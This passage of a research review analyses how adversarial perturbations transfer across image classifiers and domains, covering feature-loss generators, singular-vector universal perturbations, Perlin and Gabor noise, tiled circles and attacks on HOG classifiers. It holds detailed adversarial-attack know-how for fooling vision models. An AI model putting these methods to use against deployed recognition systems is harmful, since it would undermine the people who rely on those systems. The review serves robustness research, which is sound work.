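and multiplies both sets of features by this map, position by position, before computing their cosine similarity. Suppose three feature maps have values of 6, 5 and 1 on the bird and 0, 1 and 5 on a patch of background. The averages are 4 and 2. Because the map multiplies both the clean and the perturbed features, products from the bird get four times the weight of products from the background. One misdirected map then has little influence.

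### Compared with attacks on the output

The main comparison is with a generator that Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet with Naseer and colleagues' relativistic loss, labelled "output loss" in the table. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, in per cent. Without an attack, the targets averaged 85.42% on the coarse-grained datasets and 90.85% on the fine-grained ones.

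| Surrogate | Datasets | Output loss | Feature loss | With random normalization | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Coarse | 65.97 | 59.94 | 57.30 | 59.66 |
| VGG-19 | Coarse | 74.30 | 59.93 | 58.35 | 60.14 |
| ResNet-152 | Coarse | 65.92 | 64.59 | 61.98 | 64.76 |
| DenseNet-169 | Coarse | 65.14 | 66.73 | 62.85 | 67.32 |
| VGG-16 | Fine | 69.94 | 51.07 | 43.17 | 40.65 |
| VGG-19 | Fine | 63.64 | 58.71 | 47.78 | 42.68 |
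| ResNet-152 | Fine | 57.36 | 47.08 | 38.67 | 41.60 |
| DenseNet-169 | Fine | 61.91 | 29.23 | 27.72 | 20.75 |

The feature loss did better with every surrogate on the fine-grained datasets, by 5 to 33 points, but was clearly better on the coarse-grained ones only with the two VGG surrogates. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain the larger gaps, because the standard deviation of the basic attack's results over five runs with VGG-16 was below 2 points on every dataset. The effect of attention on the coarse-grained datasets is too small to distinguish from such chance differences.

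The DenseNet-169 rows are the most informative because the two losses were almost equally effective within ImageNet. Averaged over seven ImageNet networks, accuracy fell to 12.39% with the output loss and 12.05% with the feature loss. On the fine-grained datasets, the accuracies under the same two generators differed by 33 points. This fits the argument that an attack on class scores overfits to the surrogate's own classes. But the gap disappeared on the coarse-grained datasets, and the fine-grained targets started training from ImageNet weights.

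Attacking features is not enough by itself to make perturbations transfer well. Dispersion reduction, an older attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image by flattening the surrogate's feature maps, left the fine-grained targets with 86.25% accuracy when VGG-16 was the surrogate. An output attack that also perturbs each image separately, using momentum and random resizing, left them with 71.49% accuracy. Much of the new method's strength may therefore come from its generator.

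Zhang and colleagues give no noise baseline. On the fine-grained datasets, the weak result for dispersion reduction is a rough substitute for one, since it shows that a perturbation with the same budget can cause a drop of less than 5 points. On the coarse-grained datasets, even a plain multi-step attack on VGG-16's output caused an 11-point drop, so part of the 25-point drop under the feature loss may be damage that many perturbations would cause.

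*CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also reports a reversed ranking. Li and colleagues trained sixteen target networks from scratch on comic books, flowers, birds and food, and attacked them with generators that the earlier groups had released. On average, the output loss beat both extended versions of the feature loss on all four datasets. On birds, for instance, it succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random normalization and 41.3% for attention. Li and colleagues used a budget of 16 and blurred the perturbed images, as the output-loss method does. The blurring may have put the feature attacks at a disadvantage.

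### The depth experiment

To find out which layer to attack, Zhang and colleagues trained separate generators against layers from shallow to deep in each of the four surrogates. They then averaged the remaining accuracy over the coarse-grained datasets, the fine-grained datasets and ImageNet. In general, attacks on shallow and middle layers transferred better to other domains, while those on deep layers transferred better to other ImageNet networks.

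ResNet-152 illustrates the pattern:

| Attacked block | Position in the network | Image pixels per grid cell | Where this depth worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2_3 | End of the first stage, about layer 10 of 152 | 4 by 4 | Coarse-grained datasets |
| Conv3_8 | End of the second stage, about layer 34 | 8 by 8 | Fine-grained datasets |
| Conv5_3 | End of the last stage, about layer 151 | 32 by 32 | ImageNet |

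Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-level features are more similar across domains and high-level features more specific to one domain. Their experiment is the most direct support for the shared-features explanation because it changed the attacked layer while keeping the surrogate, the generator's architecture, the training images and the loss the same. The attack on the early block did better than the attack on the late block in other domains but worse within ImageNet, which would be unexpected if it were simply the stronger attack.

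The experiment leaves several differences uncontrolled. Zhang and colleagues did not match the attacks by how much they changed the features, and the same fall in cosine similarity may do more damage at one depth than at another. A matched test could stop training each generator once it had changed some common quantity, such as the surrogate's last feature maps, by the same amount.

Image size is another possible cause. The generator processes each image at its own resolution, and CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, the width of a single grid cell in Conv5_3. A generator trained against that block may rely on patterns too broad to fit in such a small image. This could explain why the early block was best for the coarse-grained datasets. It does not explain why a middle block beat a late one on the fine-grained datasets, which have the largest images. The ImageNet weights of those target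 models might explain that result.

The experiment also does not separate depth from spatial frequency. A loss computed on 4-pixel cells probably encourages finer patterns than one computed on 32-pixel cells, and finer patterns might transfer better whichever features they disturb. Fine detail mattered to the output-loss attack, since smoothing with a 3 by 3 filter raised remaining accuracy on the coarse-grained datasets from 65.97% to 77.78% with VGG-16 as the surrogate. A fairer comparison would match the amplitudes of the early-layer and late-layer perturbations at every frequency before testing them.

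Later work has mostly taken the choice of layer as given. *AIM* (2025), a generator attack, uses the same middle layers and the same three fine-grained datasets. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares many transfer attacks, but only on ImageNet images.

### Middle layers and the chest X-ray surrogate

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, had already trained generators on a feature loss. Theirs maximizes the squared distance between clean and perturbed features:

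$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}=\|f_L(x)-f_L(x')\|^2$$

Unlike cosine similarity, this distance also grows when a perturbation only amplifies existing features, and a few very strong responses can dominate it. *NAT* (2025) examined a generator trained this way and found that it mainly disrupted a small set of closely related feature maps in the attacked layer.

Nakka and Salzmann argue that middle layers are the best compromise. Early filters detect colours and edges, middle filters detect textures and similar patterns, and late filters respond to objects, so they are too specific to the task. Early layers share the most basic patterns, but disrupting them took a larger budget because a small perturbation barely changes the response of a simple edge filter. For a Sobel filter, a budget of 10 can shift the response by less than a tenth of what a sharp edge produces, whereas later layers combine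 many such shifts.

In their supplement, Nakka and Salzmann tested this with five surrogates, attacking each at a series of depths and using 10,000 training images from each of ImageNet, comics and paintings. A middle layer almost always worked best, whichever network was the target. They also compared their generator with a ten-step attack that used the same feature loss on each image separately. On average, the generator fooled other ImageNet networks 86.8% of the time and the ten-step attack 41.8%, which supports the suspicion that much of the attack's strength comes from the generator.

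Nakka and Salzmann's layer test conflicts with part of Zhang and colleagues' 2022 depth experiment. The layer test's targets were all ImageNet networks, so the last layers should have done best if Zhang and colleagues' result held, but they did not. The two groups used different losses and very different amounts of training data. Zhang and colleagues also included the surrogate itself in their ImageNet averages, at least in their main comparison. If they did the same in the depth experiment, this could have favoured late layers. The reversal between domains is therefore less certain than it looks, although the layer test gives no evidence about targets outside ImageNet.

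As further evidence, the supplement reports how similarly two networks represent the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle layers of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 score 0.76. But a pair of early layers and a pair of late layers in the same table each score 0.74, so the measure does not show that the middle layers are especially similar. The comparison uses only ImageNet networks and images.

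Their repeat of the ChexNet experiment, which again targets ImageNet networks, is more useful here. The table gives the average fooling rate in per cent on five targets at a perturbation budget of 10.

| Generator's training images | Plain output loss | Relativistic output loss | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 X-rays | 37.1 | 34.5 | 60.4 |
| 10,000 comics | 60.9 | 52.1 | 69.0 |
| 40,000 comics | 60.9 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
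| 10,000 paintings | 68.0 | 54.1 | 71.9 |
| 80,000 paintings | 68.0 | 57.5 | 70.7 |

These results supply most of the control missing in 2019. With 10,000 images of each kind, X-rays still did worst under every loss, so dataset size does not explain their weakness. Too little training does not explain it either, since the X-ray generator made fifty passes over its images and the generators for the full comics and paintings datasets made ten.

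The gap between X-rays and paintings was 20 points with the relativistic loss and 11.5 with the feature loss. On DenseNet-121, the X-ray generator trained with the feature loss had a fooling rate of 65.0%, far above the 17.05% Naseer and colleagues measured for noise. The near-failure of their X-ray generator on that network was therefore largely due to its loss function. The relativistic loss also did worse than the plain one with nearly all the training sets, although it was designed to improve transfer.

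These results show that features learned from X-rays can guide a strong attack on photograph classifiers, but they are weaker evidence that the features must be early. Nakka and Salzmann attacked ChexNet at a block they number 12. If the numbering matches their similarity table, block 12 is the deepest of the five positions they compared in that architecture, and well past the middle block they recommend for the ImageNet version of the same network.

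### A generator trained on birds

Zhang and colleagues also replaced ImageNet as the source. They trained a generator on 5,794 bird photographs against a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species, then tested it on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the target's accuracy from 93.78% to 82.62%. The generator trained on ImageNet against ResNet-152, the original surrogate closest to ResNet-50, reduced it to 65.49%.

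They take this as a reason to train on a large dataset, but size may not be what matters. Nakka and Salzmann varied the number of ImageNet photographs used for training and found that transfer to other ImageNet networks levelled off at about 5,000, fewer than the number of bird photographs. Variety could matter, because 5,000 ImageNet photographs show far more kinds of object and surface than the bird photographs do. Training time could also matter, because Zhang and colleagues' standard procedure of one pass in batches of 16 would give the bird generator about 360 updates and the ImageNet generator about 80,000.

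The bird generator cut accuracy by 34 points on aircraft and 25 points on cars, roughly 70 to 75% of what the ImageNet generator achieved with ResNet-152, but only about 40% as much on CIFAR-10. A shortage of data or training should weaken the attack on all of these datasets. The uneven loss suggests instead that the features learned from large, detailed bird photographs are of limited generality and a poor guide to what matters in tiny pictures.

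The comparison changed both the generator's training images and the surrogate's features, so it can't show which caused the difference. It would help to train two more generators, one on ImageNet photographs against the bird network and one on bird photographs against an ImageNet network. All the generators would need the same number of updates. If the second new generator did well on CIFAR-10 and the first did badly, the surrogate's features would be the cause.

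### Transformer surrogates

The surrogates so far were all convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and each layer mixes information between patches from anywhere in the image. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of losses using a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels as the surrogate. Averaged over twelve other ImageNet networks, the fooling rate was 75.6% for the output loss and 26.1% for Zhang and colleagues' feature loss. The advantage of feature attacks evidently does not carry over to every architecture.

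Wu and colleagues got better results from two transformers trained without labels, DINO and MAE. DINO learns to give matching descriptions of different views of the same image, and MAE learns to fill in hidden patches. For each model, they trained generators against layers 1 to 11. Transfer tended to improve with depth up to layer 10 and fell at layer 11. The targets were ImageNet networks, so the result resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that deep layers work best within ImageNet.

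They then attacked layer 10 and tested the generators on the same seven datasets as Zhang and colleagues. A generator trained against DINO alone succeeded on an average of about 57% of images across the nine fine-grained targets, and one trained against both transformers succeeded on about 70%. Zhang and colleagues' basic method scored between 52% and 68% on those targets, depending on its convolutional surrogate. The generators trained against both transformers averaged between 21% and 26% on the coarse-grained datasets, and the basic method averaged between 22% and 31%.

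A deep layer can therefore guide an attack on other domains about as well as a middle convolutional layer can. One plausible reason is that DINO and MAE never learned ImageNet's classes, so even their deep features are not specific to those classes. If so, attacks on the late layers of ordinary classifiers transfer poorly because of the labels the classifiers were trained on, and depth matters only because layers near the output depend more on those labels. Repeating the layer-by-layer test on the seven datasets with two transformers, one trained with labels and one without, would show whether this explanation is right.

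## Perturbations and classifiers with little or no learned network

Every attack described so far used a fully trained surrogate against a fully trained target, and most also used a trained generator. Removing some of these parts can show which ones transfer depends on. Researchers have computed perturbations from a network's early layers and a few dozen photographs, produced perturbations with formulas from computer graphics, and attacked classifiers with hand-designed edge detectors.

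### Singular vectors of an early layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, replaced the generator with a short calculation that finds one fixed pattern for all images. The calculation uses the network only up to a chosen layer and requires no labels or class scores.

Let f_i(x) be the feature maps at layer i, written out as one list. A small perturbation v changes this list almost in proportion to its size:

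$$f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\approx J_i(x)\,v$$

The matrix J_i(x), called the Jacobian, has one row per feature value and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that feature changes as that pixel gets brighter. If a layer only applied the Sobel filter, each row would hold the filter's nine weights in the columns for the pixels the filter covers, and zeros elsewhere.

A universal pattern has to work on many images, so Khrulkov and Oseledets stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one tall matrix J and look for the pattern that solves

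$$\max_v \|Jv\|_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v\|_\infty=10,\qquad\text{where } \|y\|_q=\Big(\sum_k|y_k|^q\Big)^{1/q}$$

The condition on v limits the largest change to any pixel, ‖v‖_∞, which is the usual perturbation budget. A larger q gives more weight to the largest feature changes. With q = 2, a change twice as large counts four times as much, and with q = 10 it counts about a thousand times as much. The solution is a generalized singular vector. The ordinary leading singular vector is the direction that a matrix stretches most when both the pattern and the feature changes are measured with the 2-norm.

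The power method finds such a vector by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with a random pattern v.
2. Compute y = Jv, the change that v causes in every feature of every image in the batch.
3. Replace each y_k with sign(y_k)|y_k|^(q−1), which gives the largest changes more weight.
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of J. This gives one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel would increase the weighted changes.
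5. Keep only the sign of each number, multiply it by 10, and return to step 2 until the pattern settles.

A row of three pixels shows how these steps produce stripes. Suppose the layer has two features, the first pixel minus the second and the second minus the third. Take q = 2, so that step 3 has no effect, and leave out the factor of 10. Starting from the pattern (1, −1, −1), the features change by (2, 0). Step 4 gives (2, −2, 0), and the signs are (1, −1, 0). In the next round, the features change by (2, −1), step 4 gives (2, −3, 1), and the signs are (1, −1, 1). Further rounds don't change this pattern. The method arrives at alternating stripes because the edge detectors respond to them most strongly.

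For a real network, J would take up about 30 terabytes, so Khrulkov and Oseledets never write it out. Standard deep-learning software can compute the products in steps 2 and 4 directly, with the same kind of derivative used in training. With 32 photographs and 30 rounds, the whole calculation took about a minute on one graphics processor.

### Few images, early layers

For their main experiment, Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 photographs, a budget of 10 and q = 10, and tested the patterns on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The best layer in both VGG networks was the second pooling layer, which comes after only four convolutional layers. Its pattern fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the photographs and VGG-19 on 60%. The best layer in ResNet-50 was the first, with a fooling rate of 44%.

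Sixteen photographs were enough for a rate of 56% on VGG-19. The universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached about 20% with 128 photographs, and their published results suggest that it needs around 3,000 to reach 60%. An attack on an early layer needs few images because the layer applies the same filters at every position, so each photograph supplies thousands of examples. An attack on ResNet-50's first layer may need no images, because that layer is a convolution, which only multiplies and adds, so its Jacobian consists of the filter weights and is the same for every image.

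Patterns computed from layers near the input generally had higher fooling rates than those from layers near the output. The advantage was modest in ResNet-50, where a pattern from a layer in the last stage still fooled the network on 34% of the photographs. These rates were measured on the surrogate, so they do not test whether patterns from early layers transfer better between domains.

The patterns also worked on other networks. The table gives fooling rates in per cent, using the best layer of each surrogate.

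| Surrogate | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| VGG-19 | 60 | 60 | 47 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 38 | 44 |

The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-50 more often than the patterns computed from those networks did. This would be odd if the attack exploited peculiarities of the surrogate. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges, so a pattern full of false edges disrupts any of them. They also note that their patterns resemble published pictures of what excites the edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. The resemblance is weak evidence, because both methods search for inputs that strongly excite an early layer.

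Another explanation is based on frequency. Tsuzuku (2019) notes in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that the ordinary singular vectors of a linear convolutional layer are Fourier waves, so single waves can also serve as perturbations. For such a layer, the pattern that excites the filters most is nearly the same as the frequency that the layer amplifies most.

Khrulkov and Oseledets did not test random noise, and all three of their networks had learned ImageNet's classes. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets, 2024) provides a partial substitute for the missing noise test. It repeated the attack on nine ImageNet networks with 256 photographs, using the best layer and q for each network. Fooling rates ranged from 13.5% on EfficientNet-B3 to 50.1% on ResNet-101. Another kind of universal attack, fitted to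 the same number of photographs with the same budget, had fooling rates of only 8% to 19%, which gives a rough idea of how little a poorly chosen pattern achieves.

Early layers again did better, even in two vision transformers, where the fooling rates were 26.0% and 31.1%. But a transformer's early layers may have a different weakness from those of a convolutional network. When Kuvshinova and colleagues restricted the attack to 5% of the pixels and allowed much larger changes, the pattern for one transformer formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between its image patches. A convolutional network has no such borders, so this pattern works through something other than shared edge detectors.

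### Perlin and Gabor noise

Singular vectors still depend on learned filters. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, created perturbations without a surrogate. They had noticed that universal perturbations look like procedural noise, the patterns that computer-graphics artists generate from formulas to imitate natural surfaces, and they tried two common kinds of this noise as perturbations.

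Perlin noise starts from a grid of points laid over the image, each with a random direction. Every grid point defines a slope that gets brighter in its direction and darker in the opposite one. Inside a grid square, the formula blends the slopes of the four corners. The weight of the far side is s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t is the fraction of the way across. A quarter of the way across, the far side has a weight of only about 0.10, so the nearer corners dominate and the result is a landscape of smooth hills and valleys. Adding copies at finer scales gives a surface S(x, y), and a sine function then turns it into bands:

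$$G(x,y)=\sin\big(2\pi\varphi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

The bands follow the hills like contour lines on a map, and a larger φ makes them thinner.

Gabor noise is a sum of many copies of one small patch of stripes, placed at random points. The patch is a wave that fades out from its centre, like the Gabor filters in many networks' first layers:

$$g=\exp(-\pi\sigma^2 r^2)\,\cos(2\pi u/\lambda)$$

Here r is a point's distance from the centre of the patch, u is that distance measured straight across the stripes, λ is the width of one full stripe cycle, and σ controls how quickly the stripes fade. If every copy has the same direction, the noise looks like slightly irregular stripes.

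Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, drew 1,000 Gabor patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 12. Their baseline was noise that randomly moves every pixel value up or down by 12. The table gives median fooling rates.

| Network | Random noise (%) | Gabor noise (%) | Excess (points) |
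|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0 | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8 | 46.8 | 21.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.2 | 34.9 | 21.7 |

This noise is a stricter baseline than the Gaussian noise in the chest X-ray experiment because it changes every pixel by the full budget. Gabor noise, a field of smooth stripes, changes most pixels by less, so its advantage comes from its pattern rather than its size.

The 2018 experiments included Perlin noise and used a budget of 16. Their error rates include photographs that the network misclassified even without a perturbation. Inception-v3 had an error rate of 22.3% on clean photographs. With a typical pattern of each kind, the rate rose to 27.0% for random noise, 49.1% for Gabor noise and 57.7% for Perlin noise. Patterns that worked well on one network usually worked well on the others. One Perlin pattern raised the error rate to 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50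 and 73.2% on Inception-v3.

### A harder baseline for transfer

A pattern made without a surrogate contains no information about any network's classes or weights. If it works nearly as well as a perturbation made with a surrogate, the surrogate contributed little. The table compares the Gabor results with those of earlier attacks on the same two architectures, giving fooling rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | Network used to compute it | Budget | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
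|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random plus-or-minus noise | None | 12 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Gabor noise, median pattern | None | 12 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| Singular vector | The target itself | 10 | 60 | 44 |
| Relativistic generator trained on comics | Chest X-ray network | 10 | 48.5 | 33.7 |

The budgets differ slightly and the groups used different copies of the networks, so small gaps in the results are not meaningful. A random field of stripes did about as well as a pattern computed from the target's own early layer, and at least as well as the best generator that Naseer and colleagues trained against the chest X-ray network. Their generator's advantage over random noise therefore does not prove that it learned about the X-ray network's weaknesses, because a generator that learned to draw stripes of a suitable width would have done equally well.

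The feature-loss generators of Nakka and Salzmann are harder to explain this way. Trained on X-rays against the same X-ray network, they fooled five ImageNet networks about 60% of the time. Testing Gabor and Perlin noise on the same five networks would show how much of that rate depends on the X-ray network.

### Edges, frequencies or textures?

Like the two-pixel stripes that suit the Sobel filter, Gabor noise fits all three explanations at once, so its success cannot decide between them.

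The noise does meet one requirement of the frequency explanation. The copies land at random points, so the crests of the stripes fall in more or less random places, and the noise still works. The exact position of each wave is evidently not essential. But randomly placed stripes still create edges everywhere in the image, and an edge filter would respond to them wherever they fell.

Gabor and Perlin noise give contradictory evidence about frequency. In the 2018 experiments, Co and colleagues found that wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective, while thinner bands made Perlin noise more effective on the ordinary networks. The two may be approaching the same best width from opposite sides, but a simple correlation between a setting and the error rate cannot show this. Comparing each pattern's error rate with its measured energy in each frequency band could show it.

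If networks process the noise as a texture, one might expect them to classify the images as objects with that texture. This happened with some patterns. Inception-v3 classified 37.8% of the images fooled by the strongest Gabor pattern as "window screen", and Perlin noise often produced "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". But for about 90% of Gabor patterns, no single class accounted for more than 9% of images. Co and colleagues conclude that most patterns disturb general low-level features. The results fit that explanation, but a false texture mixing with the real one could also produce many different labels.

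*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) tests the texture explanation more directly, using a version of ResNet-50 that relies less on texture because it was trained on photographs with randomly swapped textures. A universal perturbation computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 raised that network's error rate to 92.5%. On the network trained with swapped textures, the same perturbation produced an error rate of only 48.3%, compared with about 40% on clean photographs. This favours the texture explanation, but a perturbation computed on the altered network itself produced an error rate of 92.4%. Relying less on texture evidently changed which perturbations worked without making the network more robust.

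### Hand-drawn circles on birds, cars and aircraft

All these tests used ImageNet photographs. Co and colleagues also attacked YOLO v3, which draws boxes around objects in everyday photographs, so this test changed the task more than the images. Three-quarters of their Perlin patterns at least halved the network's average precision, a combined score for finding and naming objects. They argue that this is evidence against the texture explanation, because the detector must also locate objects. The argument is weak, because a detector can find an object by its surface as easily as by its outline. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) extends the attack to two other noise formulas and to the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

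Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest example of a change of domain in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. They drew concentric circles with ordinary plotting software and tiled the drawing across the image. They then blurred the photograph, added the fine detail of the circles, and kept each pixel's change within the budget.

With a budget of 10, the circles caused errors on an average of 38.85% of images across nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. The feature-loss generators from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, averaged 35.50% with VGG-19 as the surrogate and 48.05% with ResNet-152. On one car classifier, the circles caused more errors than either generator. Much of the generators' cross-domain success may therefore be achievable without a surrogate or training images.

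The comparison lacks a noise baseline, and the blurring makes it harder to interpret. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16, blurring raised the average success rate from 84.72% to 88.67%, so most of the damage came from the circles. Blurring could matter more for bird species, which often differ in fine markings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately on the bird classifiers. These classifiers also started from ImageNet weights, so the result may not hold for a network that learned its filters from other data.

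A cleaner comparison in the same work used two kinds of random noise, both of which moved the affected pixels by the full budget. One changed scattered pixels independently, and the other gave each affected row of pixels a single random sign, which produced irregular horizontal stripes. The striped noise always did better against ImageNet networks, and its lead grew as it covered more of the image.

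The Sobel filter suggests why. When the filter is oriented to detect horizontal edges and each row of the perturbation has a single sign, the weights within each row add up, to 4 for the top row and −4 for the bottom. With a budget of 10, random row signs shift the filter's response with a standard deviation of 10/255 × √32 ≈ 0.22, compared with 0.14 for independent pixel noise. Giving a whole row the same sign therefore strengthens the effect even when that sign is random. The stripes also vary in width, so a narrow frequency band is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is flawed because each row had the same sign in all three colour channels, while the independent noise treated the channels separately, so part of the difference may come from colour.

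The networks' mistakes also give some support to the texture explanation. With a budget of 16, "shower curtain" accounted for about 76% of ResNet-152's errors. The most common wrong answer was "peacock" for DenseNet-121, "spider web" for VGG-19 and "bottle cap" for SqueezeNet, a small network. All of these objects can show rings or repeated round markings, and the fine detail in photographs of shower curtains does contain repeated circles. The perturbation's circles seem to have provided a false texture that different networks matched to different objects.

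Fine detail taken from real photographs was far less effective. Perturbations made from the detail of a robin, a terrier, a fungus or a flower head had average success rates of 26% to 39%, compared with 89% for the circles. Photographs have weaker contrast than a line drawing, so these perturbations probably changed most pixels by less than the budget allowed. Measuring how much of the gap is due to repetition would require comparing perturbations with changes of the same size.

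### Histograms of oriented gradients

The targets can lose their learned filters too. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, computed perturbations with VGG-16 and tested them on classifiers that used histograms of oriented gradients. Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, designed this edge descriptor for finding people in photographs. It has no learned weights and works as follows:

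1. At each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the brightness of the upper neighbour from that of the lower one. The two differences give the strength and direction of any edge there.
2. Divide the image into square cells, for example 8 by 8 pixels. In each cell, make a histogram of edge directions in which every pixel counts in proportion to its edge strength.
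3. Group neighbouring cells into blocks, and divide the numbers in each block by their overall length, so that dim and bright parts of the image become comparable.
4. Join the numbers from all blocks into one list and pass it to a classifier.

Hsain and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. They used cells of 8 by 8 pixels, six directions and one cell per block, which reduced each picture to 64 × 6 = 384 numbers. They expected that such a coarse summary might filter out faint perturbations.

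However, a budget of 4 lets the difference between two pixels change by up to 8 brightness levels. In a patch of sky where neighbouring pixels differ by only 2 or 3 levels, the perturbation can determine the direction of nearly every edge. If each cell forms its own block, step 3 then scales up these false edges to count as much as the outline of an aircraft elsewhere in the picture. Larger blocks should help, because a smooth cell is scaled together with neighbours that contain real edges. Hsain and colleagues found smaller losses with larger blocks, which they attribute to averaging within the block.

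They tested eight settings of the descriptor and budget, each with four conventional classifiers. With a budget of 4, a one-step attack lowered accuracy by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. A ten-step attack did less damage in all 32 comparisons, although it was stronger against VGG-16 itself, leaving about 1% accuracy compared with 18% for the one-step attack.

### Memorized training images

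These losses are hard to interpret because Hsain and colleagues tested the classifiers on the same images used to train them. They also measured accuracy on unseen images when choosing the classifiers' settings, so the two accuracies can be compared. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the basic descriptor with a budget of 4.

| Classifier | Clean, unseen images | Clean training images | Training images, one-step attack | Training images, ten-step attack |
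|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by majority vote among the three stored images most similar to it. A clean training image is its own closest match, so one of the three votes is always right, but any change to the image can spoil that match. Even under the one-step attack, the classifier was more accurate on training images than on clean images it had not seen. The kernel support vector machine, which can bend its class boundaries around individual examples, lost more than half its accuracy on training images, but this left it only slightly below its accuracy on clean unseen images.

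Much of the damage may therefore be the loss of memorized answers. Random noise might have caused the same loss, and Hsain and colleagues report no random-noise control. The linear support vector machine is the exception, because its flat class boundaries had memorized almost nothing. Its accuracy still fell from 42.0% to 27.4%, a relative loss of about 35%, and its relative losses ranged from about 24% to 41% across all settings with a budget of 4. These losses are the experiment's best evidence that the perturbations damaged useful edge information, though noise might explain part of them.

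The 32 wins for the one-step attack are also weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be, because they all come from one dataset, one surrogate and the same few sets of perturbed images. AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 90% to about 77% under the one-step attack and to about 83% under the ten-step attack, so the reversal does not depend on the edge descriptor. This weakens Hsain and colleagues' proposal that the ten-step attack exploits high-level features peculiar to VGG-16, which the descriptor does not use.

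A simpler explanation is that the one-step attack makes larger changes. It moves every pixel by the full budget, while the ten-step attack can move some pixels by less. Hsain and colleagues report nearly equal average similarities between clean and perturbed images for the two attacks, 0.831 and 0.832 with a budget of 8, but these values don't rule this explanation out because they are far too low for such small changes. For a picture of ordinary brightness, changes of at most 8 levels should leave the cosine similarity above 0.99. Either the similarities were computed on something other than pixel values, or the perturbations exceeded their budget.

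The surrogate and the descriptor may not share a frequency preference either. The descriptor's difference filter responds most to stripes that repeat every four pixels. VGG-16 received the same pictures enlarged from 64 to 224 pixels, which stretches those stripes to 14 pixels per cycle. A small edge filter of the same kind responds less than half as strongly at that spacing. If four-pixel stripes caused the damage, VGG-16 probably detected them with filters that cover a wider area than those in its first layer.

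The experiment suggests that a perturbation from a trained network can disturb edge statistics enough to mislead a classifier with no learned filters. It does not test transfer between domains, because VGG-16 and the classifiers were all trained on the same photographs, with the same ten CIFAR-10 classes. To test cross-domain transfer, one could compute the perturbations with a network trained on chest X-rays and score the linear classifier on unseen CIFAR-10 images, with random noise as a control.

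## Targets that inherited their early layers from ImageNet

According to the shared-features explanation, networks trained on unrelated images develop similar early filters independently. Much of the published evidence can't show this, because developers first trained the X-ray, bird, car and aircraft networks on a large dataset (pretraining), then continued from the same weights on a new task (fine-tuning). If the first dataset was ImageNet, the network began its new task with filters learned from photographs, and it may have kept from pretraining any weakness it shares with ImageNet networks.

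### Where each network's weights came from

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest case. It took a DenseNet already trained on ImageNet, replaced the last layer with a single output for pneumonia, and trained all 121 layers on chest X-rays. It also normalized the X-rays with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, so the input suited the filters the network already had.

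Zhang and colleagues trained the bird, car and aircraft targets with a method from Chen and colleagues (2019), *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and VGG-16 from ImageNet weights, which they describe as standard practice. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50 and two larger networks, SENet154 and SE-ResNet101, which very probably started from ImageNet weights too.

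The method also cuts each training photograph into a grid, usually 7 by 7, shuffles nearby tiles, and trains the network to recognize both the shuffled version and the original. This encourages the network to use local detail, so the resulting targets may be unusually sensitive to changes in local patterns, whatever weights they started from.

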